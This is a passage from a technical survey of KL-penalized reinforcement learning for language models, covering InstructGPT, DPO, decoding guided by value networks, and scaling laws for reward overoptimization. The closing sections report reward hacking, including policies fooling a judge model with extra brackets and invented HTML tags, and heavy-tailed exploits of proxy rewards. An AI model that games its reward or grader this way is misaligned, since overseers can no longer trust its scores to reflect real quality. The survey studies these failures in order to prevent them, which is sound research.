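| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, a stronger penalty. On the smallest model, they removed the extra data and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Reward fell significantly, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference instead of the supervised model gave similar results.

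The two terms limit different things. If D is the distribution of the original data, then

E_D[log π] = E_D[log D] − KL(D‖π),

and the first term on the right does not depend on π. Training on the original data therefore minimizes a KL divergence too, but with the data as the first argument. It raises the loss whenever the policy gives little probability to text that occurs in the data. The RLHF penalty compares the models only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Few of those prompts resembled the tests, so a policy could stay close to the reference on its usual answers and still change elsewhere. This would explain the failure of the stronger penalty, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

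The original data could not replace the penalty either, because models with the added training on that data still received poor human ratings at β = 0. Those ratings were fairly insensitive to the exact value of κ. Adding the data had little effect on which responses labelers preferred, but it protected abilities that their comparisons rarely tested.

### What was kept and what changed

| Component | Music and dialogue, 2016–2019 | Human preferences, 2019–2022 |
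|---|---|---|
| **Kept:** objective | Expected reward minus β times KL divergence | The same |
| **Kept:** reference | A frozen network trained on data | A frozen language model, later one trained on examples of the task |
| **Kept:** penalty on each step | log(π/π₀) for each note or token | The same |
| **Changed:** learning method | Estimating the value of every possible next token | Policy gradients with PPO |
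| **Changed:** training samples | Recorded conversations, in the dialogue work | Fresh responses from the current policy |
| **Changed:** reward | Hand-written rules and formulas | A network trained on human comparisons |

The plain Q-learning version of the earlier method does not fully fit the first row, because it left out the entropy part of the divergence. The music models had also learned from fresh samples, so the change in the fifth row applies only to dialogue.

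PPO needs the value of each state but not of every action. It therefore takes no maximum over 50,257 estimated values, which avoids the error that such a maximum caused in offline Q-learning. Olivecrona and colleagues had already trained a molecule-design policy directly against a frozen reference in 2017, but Ziegler and colleagues do not cite that work.

The penalty can also be used without PPO. In the summarization experiments of *REBEL* (2024), PPO and two simpler policy-gradient methods all used a KL coefficient of 0.05. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) returns to action values and compares a token-level method based on them with PPO on summarization and dialogue.

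### Two references at once

RLHF with PPO compares the policy with two earlier models. The clipping rule uses the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, and the KL penalty uses the frozen model. The first comparison comes from robot learning and the second from *Sequence Tutor*.

PPO's clipping alone places almost no restriction on where the policy ends up. InstructGPT used the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a useful token has a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 while learning from one batch brings no further gain. The next batch starts from 0.12, so the limit becomes 0.144. After ten batches the probability could reach 0.62 without exceeding the limit on any of them, and InstructGPT trained on 500 batches.

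Because the reference is frozen, the penalty reflects the policy's total change from it. At β = 0.02, the penalty for sampling this token is 0.004 points after the first batch and 0.036 after the tenth. The penalty does not make any single update safer, since it is the same after one large step as after ten small ones that end in the same place.

The two references also guard against different errors. Clipping limits the mismatch between the policy being updated and the one that produced the samples, which would be a problem even with a perfect reward. Staying close to the frozen model helps keep the reward accurate, because the reward model was trained on texts similar to those the frozen model produces. Retraining the reward model on newer responses should therefore change which texts it scores accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*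 (2025) retrains the reward model in rounds and uses the previous round's policy, instead of the initial policy, as the KL reference. The paper acknowledges that this change of reference effectively weakens the penalty.

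## 2021–2026: The closed-form solution applied to language models

Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimal policy for their penalized objective and then used PPO to approximate it. They gave no reference or derivation for the formula, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Other researchers started from the formula. Some trained models to match the exponentially tilted distribution directly, and others used it to steer a model without changing its weights. The formula suits text because penalized text generation belongs to the class of problems that Todorov described in 2006.

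### Text generation as a linearly solvable problem

In linearly solvable decision problems, as Dvijotham and Todorov define them, the controller sets the probabilities of the next states directly. A language model meets this condition exactly, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text, and different tokens give different texts. Choosing the probabilities of the next token is therefore the same as choosing the probabilities of the next state. The reference model supplies the passive dynamics.

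The Bellman equation is linear only without discounting. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the discount factor to 1, as is usual for language models.

Suppose the reward r arrives only when the response is complete. Let V(s) be the highest penalized value attainable from the prefix s, and let z(s) = exp(V(s)/β) be its desirability. A finished response y has z(y) = exp(r(y)/β). An unfinished prefix earns nothing by itself, so Todorov's linear equation reduces to

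z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) z(s + a).

Substituting this equation into itself until every response is complete gives

z(s) = E_π₀[ exp(r/β) | s ].

The desirability of a prefix is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference model would finish it, just as Kappen's solution was an average over uncontrolled paths. The optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) z(s + a) / z(s).

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response cancels every z except the first and the last, leaving π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / z(prompt). The normalizing constant Z of the one-step solution is therefore the desirability of the prompt.

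Take strings of two tokens, each a or b. At each step the reference model picks a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The string "bb" earns a reward of 3, the others earn 0, and β is 1. Working backward from the finished strings gives

z(a) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

z(b) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.82

z(start) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.82 ≈ 1.76

The optimal policy chooses b first with probability 0.2 × 4.82/1.76 ≈ 0.55, then b again with probability 0.2 × e³/4.82 ≈ 0.83. This raises the probability of "bb" from 0.04 to about 0.46.

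| String | Reference probability | Optimal probability | log(π*/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.57 |
| ab | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.57 |
| ba | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.57 |
| bb | 0.04 | 0.46 | 2.43 |

If the first token is "a", no continuation can receive the reward, and the policy returns to the reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The string "ba" becomes less common even though the policy starts with "b" more often, because it rarely follows "b" with "a".

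### Why z is hard to compute

The example has only four strings to sum over, but a real model has far too many possible responses, so z must be estimated from samples. This works poorly when high-reward responses are rare under the reference model. In the example, a sample of ten strings from the reference model has about a two-in-three chance of containing no "bb", and the estimate of z(start) is then 1 instead of 1.76.

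A lower β makes the problem much worse. At β = 0.1, z(start) is about 4 × 10¹¹, nearly all of it from "bb", but ten samples still usually give an estimate of 1.

Training a network to predict z spreads the computation over many prompts, but the network can learn only from the samples it is trained on. Exact sampling also requires z for every possible next token, or tens of thousands of values at each step.

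### Specifying a distribution instead of a reward

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, wanted to control what a model writes on average. Ordinary rewards score one text at a time, so they cannot directly express a requirement such as "half of all texts should mention a female character". Khalifa and colleagues instead considered every distribution that meets the requirements and chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. If φᵢ(y) measures a feature of the text y, the solution has the form

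p(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(y) ).

This is exponential tilting with the sum in place of r/β, but here the requirements determine the weights λᵢ. Suppose 10% of the reference model's texts mention a female character and the target is 50%. The odds must rise from 1/9 to 1, so exp(λ) = 9 and λ ≈ 2.20. KL control gives the same distribution with a reward of 1 for each text that mentions a female character and β ≈ 0.46. The divergence from the reference is 0.51 nats, the minimum for any distribution that meets the target.

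If every text must have some feature, the solution removes the texts that lack it and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. For example, requiring at least one b in the two-token strings gives "ab", "ba" and "bb" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. A policy that only maximized a reward for containing b could write "ab" every time and still get the highest possible score.

Khalifa and colleagues find the weights λ by sampling texts from the pretrained model and adjusting λ until the reweighted samples have the required averages. They then train a new model π to approximate p, using a method from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019). The method draws texts from a distribution q, gives each one the weight P(y)/q(y), where P is the target before normalization, and makes the heavily weighted texts more likely under π. Dividing by the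 constant Z would rescale every weight by the same factor, so the method works without it. Khalifa and colleagues start with the pretrained model as q and replace it with π whenever π is closer to p than q is, which speeds up convergence.

This procedure minimizes KL(p‖π), which is large when the trained model gives too little probability to texts that are common under the target. KL control minimizes the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π‖π*), as Korbak and colleagues prove in the paper on distribution matching. The two orders have the same optimum if the network can represent the target exactly, but can lead to different approximations if it cannot. In tests with GPT-2, Khalifa and colleagues reported better results than strong baselines when they considered fluency, diversity and divergence from GPT-2.

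Korbak and colleagues also adapted a technique from reinforcement learning, where policy-gradient algorithms often subtract the average reward from each reward to make updates less noisy. Here the average is E_π[P/π] = Z, which does not change with the policy, so one can estimate it from samples collected throughout training. Subtracting it made the models better at meeting the requirements and made training more stable with small batches.

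RLHF and distribution matching differ less than Korbak (2024) suggests in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, where he argues that distribution matching is strictly more general and includes RLHF as a special case. Any target p that gives every text positive probability is the KL-control optimum for the reward β log(p/π₀). Once Khalifa and colleagues have found λ, for example, they could use Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ as the reward with β = 1. Their approach adds a way to choose the reward from the desired averages and a choice of which divergence to minimize.

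### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from human preferences, and π* as the posterior. In text generation, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so this posterior is not biased toward favorable random transitions.

Dividing the objective J(π) by β gives log Z − KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call this a lower bound on the log evidence, and raising it is a standard way to approximate a posterior. In the two-token example, log Z is 0.57, while the bound is 0.12 for the reference policy and 3 − log 25 ≈ −0.22 for a policy that always writes "bb".

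The main argument for this reading is that, without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning collapses the distribution onto the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues add that Khalifa and colleagues' method works well without maximizing reward. They conclude that KL control succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

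The policy collapses at the optimum, but if training stops early, it can keep much of the reference's variety. The comparison between methods is also weak evidence for the conclusion. It shows that distribution matching can work without reward maximization, but RLHF's success also depends on the reward model and the training algorithm.

Viewing fine-tuning as the approximation of a target distribution helps separate two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward or β is badly chosen, or the trained network may approximate a good target poorly. Better optimization can improve the approximation, but it can also do more harm when the target is wrong. The same distinction applies to methods that don't change the model's weights, such as discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again.

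The Bayesian reading doesn't determine β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence comes from a model of how the observations arose. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward counts as one observation that favors a response by a factor of e. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 makes the same advantage count as 50 independent observations of that strength, but that value wasn't chosen by counting evidence.

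The scale of the reward is also a convention. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. In the distribution-matching paper, they also describe β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

The Bayesian account did not explain an observation by Bai and colleagues that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. Exponential tilting produces this pattern if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy then gains σ²/β in average reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). However, this relation compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues observed a single policy during training.

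The Bayesian interpretation does not guarantee that the reference model is a good prior. A posterior can assign high probability to a wrong conclusion if the prior or the evidence is misleading, and Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are imperfect proxies that a policy can exploit. Their explanation of the penalty was still in use in 2025, when *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* justified the penalty as a way to preserve fluency and diversity.

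### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), found a way to train on human comparisons without estimating Z. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeler prefers a response y_w to a response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the two-token example, β log(π*/π₀) is 2.43 for "bb" and −0.57 for "aa". The difference is 3, the true difference in reward, so under this model a labeler prefers "bb" to "aa" about 95% of the time.

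DPO replaces π* with the model being trained, π, and minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π₀(y_l) ) )

over recorded comparisons. Minimizing this loss trains the policy and an implicit reward, r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), at the same time. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

Each update makes the preferred response y_w more likely and the rejected response y_l less likely, with a weight proportional to σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The sigmoid is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

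Rafailov and colleagues also proved that DPO can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither preferences nor the optimal policy. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO. It matched or improved on PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds for exact solutions with enough comparisons to determine the reward. With limited data, the penalty restrains the policy less than the derivation might suggest. If labelers always prefer y_w to y_l, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their log ratios grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model trained on the same comparisons also tends to widen the gap between the two responses' rewards, but RLHF then applies a separate penalty to responses that the policy generates. DPO calculates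 log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so it can shift probability toward other text without measuring that change.

### Credit for individual tokens

DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation token by token. When the reward arrives at the end, their result in terms of desirability is

β log( π*(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) = β log z(s + a) − β log z(s).

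The log ratio for a token measures how much that token improves the prospect of reward. In the example, the log ratio is 1.00 for the first b in "bb" and 1.43 for the second, which add up to 2.43 for the whole string. An initial a has a log ratio of −0.57 because it rules out the reward, and the token after it has a log ratio of zero, whether it is a or b.

A trained model's token scores can be used to estimate which tokens make a response good or bad, even though the training labels apply only to whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. They introduced two errors into a correct summary, changing a job offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. The scores identified both errors. The result is encouraging, but one edited summary can't show how reliable the scores are.

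The same equation implies that the response with the highest total reward, including the term for closeness to the reference, is also the most probable response under π*. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. With five beams, the DPO models' summaries won 10–15% more often against the preferred summaries in the dataset, according to GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the researchers took as a sign of overoptimization.

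Rafailov and colleagues also explained why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Averaged over responses from the reference, the implicit reward is

E_π₀[ β log(π/π₀) ] = −β KL(π₀‖π),

which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the two-token example the average is −0.45, although "bb" has become much more common. If the reference learned from the preferred responses, those responses must on average lose probability as the policy moves away from it. The lost probability goes to other text, and the researchers warn that this could cause overfitting.

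### Steering a frozen model

One can also leave the reference model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities with a separate value network. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) train this network to predict the average reward if the reference finishes the text, then sample from

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp( E_π₀[r | s + a]/β ).

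The exact solution uses the average of exp(r/β) instead of the exponential of the average reward. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05.

If the reference picks each branch half the time and β is 0.1, controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time, because it scores each branch as if the reference were going to make all the remaining choices. The optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time, because it can also change the later choice and earn 1 almost every time. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left and earns only 0.1.

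Zhou and colleagues also claim that their method ends closer to the reference in this example if the reference strongly prefers the right branch, but their calculation counts only the divergence at the first choice. Choosing the rewarded path on the right adds log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, so the claim holds only if the reference picks the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right.

In the exact solution, z depends only on the rewards that the reference model would earn, so Q♯ can learn it by ordinary prediction. For a problem with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise,

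z(s) = 1 + p(s) ( exp(1/β) − 1 ),

where p(s) is the probability that the reference finishes correctly from s. A network that predicts p therefore works for any β. Unlike Q-learning, this method does not use the network's own estimates as training targets, so errors do not feed back from one prefix to another.

The network still has to be accurate on the prefixes that the steered model generates. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate the first part of a response with the steered model, complete it with the reference model, and record the result. They add these examples to the data and train the network again.

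The experiments compared Q♯ with controlled decoding on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 competition problems from MATH. The value network had 1 billion parameters and the reference models had 8 billion.

| Reference model and test | Accuracy: reference | Accuracy: controlled decoding | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: controlled decoding | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
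| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Accuracy is only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with controlled decoding. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the MATH results alone would not establish an advantage. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, as it falls by about half or more in every row. The same small network also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

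Another test used graphs in which several paths leave a central node and only one reaches the goal. After ordinary training, the model picked a path at random. Q♯ and controlled decoding both corrected this almost perfectly, but REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, did no better than chance. DPO scored zero because it made both the preferred and rejected paths less likely. Since controlled decoding also succeeded, the result supports using a value network in general rather than the exact formula for z in particular.

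*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) refines this approach by improving its value estimates over several rounds, and *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) does so by using values of the same kind to guide a tree search. All these methods avoid changing a large model, but they need extra computation whenever it generates text.

### Estimating the constant in 2026

Several recent methods return to training the policy itself, with an estimate of Z in the loss. As *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes, one approach trains a small network for log Z(x) alongside the policy and minimizes the average of

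[ log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) − r(x, y)/β ]².

At the exact solution, the expression in brackets is zero for every response. Dropping log Z gives the squared loss that Olivecrona and colleagues used for molecule generation in 2017.

*GFlowRL* (2026) questions whether learning Z is worthwhile. The policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only refinement, but the network for Z is trained from scratch, and for most of training its output is close to a random function of the prompt. Replacing that output with random values gave an average accuracy of 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned Z.

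This is possible because, as in the molecule experiments, adding a constant for each prompt does not change the average update when responses come from the current policy. A poor estimate of the constant can still make individual updates noisier, which fits the finding in *GFlowRL* that the learned constant destabilized training.

Z may also be useful for scheduling training problems, as *Beyond Normalization* proposes. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z depends only on β and on how often the reference model solves the problem, so it measures the problem's difficulty. Using it this way requires a more informative estimate of Z than the experiments in *GFlowRL* produced.

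*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyzes replacing log Z with a simpler value, the average reward divided by β. The reference is the policy from the previous update. In the two-token example, this value is 0.12, while log Z is 0.57. It never exceeds log Z, and it is close to log Z when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. When it is below log Z, the target probabilities add up to more than 1 (1.56 in the example), so no policy can match them all. As the paper's title indicates, the approximation acts as additional regularization.

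### Different routes to the same formula

These researchers credit several different literatures for KL control or its solution.

| Work | Earlier work credited |
|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Csiszár and Jaynes for the form of the distribution; Jaques and Ziegler for the KL penalty |
| Korbak and colleagues, on distribution matching | Todorov and Kappen |
| Korbak and colleagues, on Bayesian inference | Levine |
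| Rafailov and colleagues, on individual tokens | Ziebart and Levine |
| *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* | Peters and Schaal; Peng and colleagues |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ziebart for the Bellman equations; Piché and others for the deterministic case |

Ziebart worked on maximum-entropy methods, including ways to infer a person's goals from their behavior. Peters and Schaal derived a reward-weighted update for robot learning before REPS. Only the distribution-matching paper names Todorov and Kappen as the source of KL control. The omission is most noticeable in *Q♯*, whose central theorem is Kappen's average over uncontrolled paths applied to text. It cites Fox, Pakman and Tishby's work on G-learning, but neither Todorov nor Kappen.

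Researchers who continued to use Todorov's equation often worked on planning. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020), for example, applies it to tasks with logical conditions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reweights a language-model agent's transitions between states instead of its responses, which is closer to Todorov's original setting. Its state spaces are small, so the transition probabilities can be measured before and after training, and the normalizing sum at each state has only a few terms.

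## Since 2022: Whether the penalty prevents reward exploitation

OpenAI added the KL penalty to InstructGPT to limit how far the policy could exploit errors in the reward model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still gives this reason for using it. Earlier evidence was mixed. Sequence Tutor generated one-atom molecules despite the penalty for diverging from its reference, while a dialogue model trained without the penalty produced a question in every turn. A proper test requires measuring both the true reward and the proxy at many distances from the reference, and human labels are too expensive for that.

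### True reward measured against KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

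The experiments used PPO and best-of-n sampling to optimize the proxy score. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

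best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 at about 20 nats. It falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and to zero at about 148.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.

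Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy reward.

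Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced reward exploitation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The penalty compared with stopping early

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied β. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A run with a penalty settled at some distance, and a run without one had about the same gold reward when it passed that distance, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

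They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why. If the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, choosing the best β or stopping point still requires an independent measure of quality.

Newer experiments found a larger benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 nano. They stopped all these runs early, based on the win rate during training. They also trained models on GSM8K's word problems, with a small language model as a judge that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

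| Task and policy size (parameters) | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

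The figures for instructions are win rates against reference answers, and those for GSM8K are true accuracies. Without a KL penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy almost stopped solving problems. The penalty prevented this collapse.

On the instruction task, the penalty beat early stopping alone at every size. The comparison favors the penalty somewhat, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best coefficient, which gave that method more attempts. They also made only one policy update per batch, so their training lacked the restraint that PPO's clipping provided in the 2022 experiments, which may be why an explicit penalty mattered more.

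Gradient regularization did even better, and it needs no reference model. It penalizes the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from points where a small change in the policy would sharply change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to lie at such points. They acknowledge that the method could favor an exploit whose reward is insensitive to small changes in the policy, though they did not observe this.

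### How much divergence the data can support

Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move K nats from the reference and M comparisons are available, the gain in true reward is at most

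σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the others. With p = 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the useful divergence is about 7.6 nats. A million comparisons raise it only to 9.9.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for growth proportional to log M and 0.571 for growth proportional to M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and exponential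 tilting of sampled responses, without training a policy or collecting human labels.

### What a KL budget allows

A divergence of 10 or 20 nats may sound small, but it permits large changes in rare behavior. Suppose the reference shows some behavior in a fraction q of its responses and the new policy shows it in a fraction p. The smallest possible divergence between them is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

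As p approaches 1, this approaches log(1/q). Making a one-in-a-million behavior nearly certain therefore takes log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, which is less than 0.03 nats per token over a 500-token response. An average of 0.05 nats per token over the same response totals 25 nats, enough even for a behavior with a reference probability of one in 72 billion. A low average per token therefore does little to rule out such changes.

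Whether training uses the budget this way depends on the reward. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a divergence of 13.8 nats lowers the objective by only 0.28 points. If the reward model overrates the rare behavior by more than that, adopting the behavior can raise the objective. On InstructGPT's scale, a response scoring 0.28 points higher than another should win just 57% of comparisons.

A bounded reward limits how much more likely the optimal policy can make any output. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image models, considers rewards of 0 or 1. With these rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded output by exp(1/β), and no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. If a faulty checker rewards only a one-in-a-million behavior, the probability of that behavior rises to about 2% at β = 0.1 but to 99.8% at β = 0.05.

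### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some rewards, keeping the KL divergence tiny does not prevent exploitation. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with a power law. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

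The construction copies the reference almost all the time but assigns a total probability of c/t to responses with rewards above t. Those responses alone contribute at least c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares two reward distributions under the reference, a power law where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ and an exponential tail where that probability is exp(−t).

| Reward threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the policy | KL with power law (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
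|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward has a power-law tail, a policy can seek more extreme rewards less often, which shrinks its divergence from the reference toward zero without reducing its average proxy reward. Its true value stays close to the reference's, provided that the true value is not also heavy-tailed, because the policy so rarely behaves differently from the reference. The average of exp(reward/β) in the closed-form solution is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no upper limit and raising β doesn't help.

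This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random strings and, for the larger one, text written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 points, at a divergence of 13.4 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out rarer errors. Any reward model with a limited input length has a maximum score, but that maximum could be high enough to cause the same problem in practice.

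Light-tailed errors are safer if they are independent of true quality. When both are normally distributed, exponential tilting raises the average of each separately, and lowering β increases true quality without limit. But true quality declined in the 2022 experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because real errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's errors have variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and are zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but its highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

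Clipping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same reward.

### References that imitate people

Another objection concerns the reference itself, which is a model that predicts people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a policy close to such a model does not rule out actions that people avoid.

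Training the reference to predict people makes KL(people‖reference) small, but safety depends on KL(policy‖people). Suppose people never take some action, but the reference and the policy both take it 1% of the time. Then KL(people‖reference) is only 0.01 nats and KL(policy‖reference) is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

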